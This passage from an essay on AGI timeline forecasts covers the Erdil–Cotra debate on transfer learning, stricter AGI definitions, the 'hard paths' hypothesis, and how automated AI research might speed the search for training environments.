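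Erdil's date is much later partly because of transfer, a model's ability to apply what it learned in one area to another. In the 2023 debate with Cotra and colleagues, neither he nor Cotra expected models to become much better at this within a few years. Erdil thought this was one of the main reasons AI wouldn't speed up the economy or its own development very much. Cotra, whose median was then 13 years, thought developers could avoid the problem by training models directly for AI research. All three participants said much better transfer would shorten their timelines substantially. Their example was a model that trains on one genre of video game and then quickly learns another. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar puzzle games are a step in that direction, so Erdil's 2023 figure may not reflect his current view.

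Stricter definitions of AGI tend to give later dates. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* defines AGI as AI that can replace people cost-effectively in more than 95% of economic activity. Even in its fast scenario, AGI is unlikely before the end of 2028 without several lucky breakthroughs, including in continuous learning and messy tasks that depend on their surroundings. In its slow scenario, training on problems with clear answers doesn't generalise, and AI still hasn't transformed the world by 2035. This is close to what the hard paths hypothesis predicts if nobody finds a better training environment.

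The forecasts also rest on different assumptions. The AI Futures Project now forecasts what would happen if AI were developed as fast as technically possible, and Greenblatt mostly leaves out aggressive government action to slow AI down. Hard paths would make even these forecast dates later, whereas a pause would delay the actual arrival without changing them.

The hypothesis may matter less for the early milestones than it seems to. If developers can automate AI research with skills they know how to train, the automated researchers could look for the missing environments. How much time this saves depends on whether the search needs more ideas or more experiments. Wiblin says replacing all of a company's researchers with AI might only double its rate of progress if computing power is the bottleneck, or might increase it 10- or 20-fold. A search that would have taken people ten years would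 take five years in the first case and six months to a year in the second.
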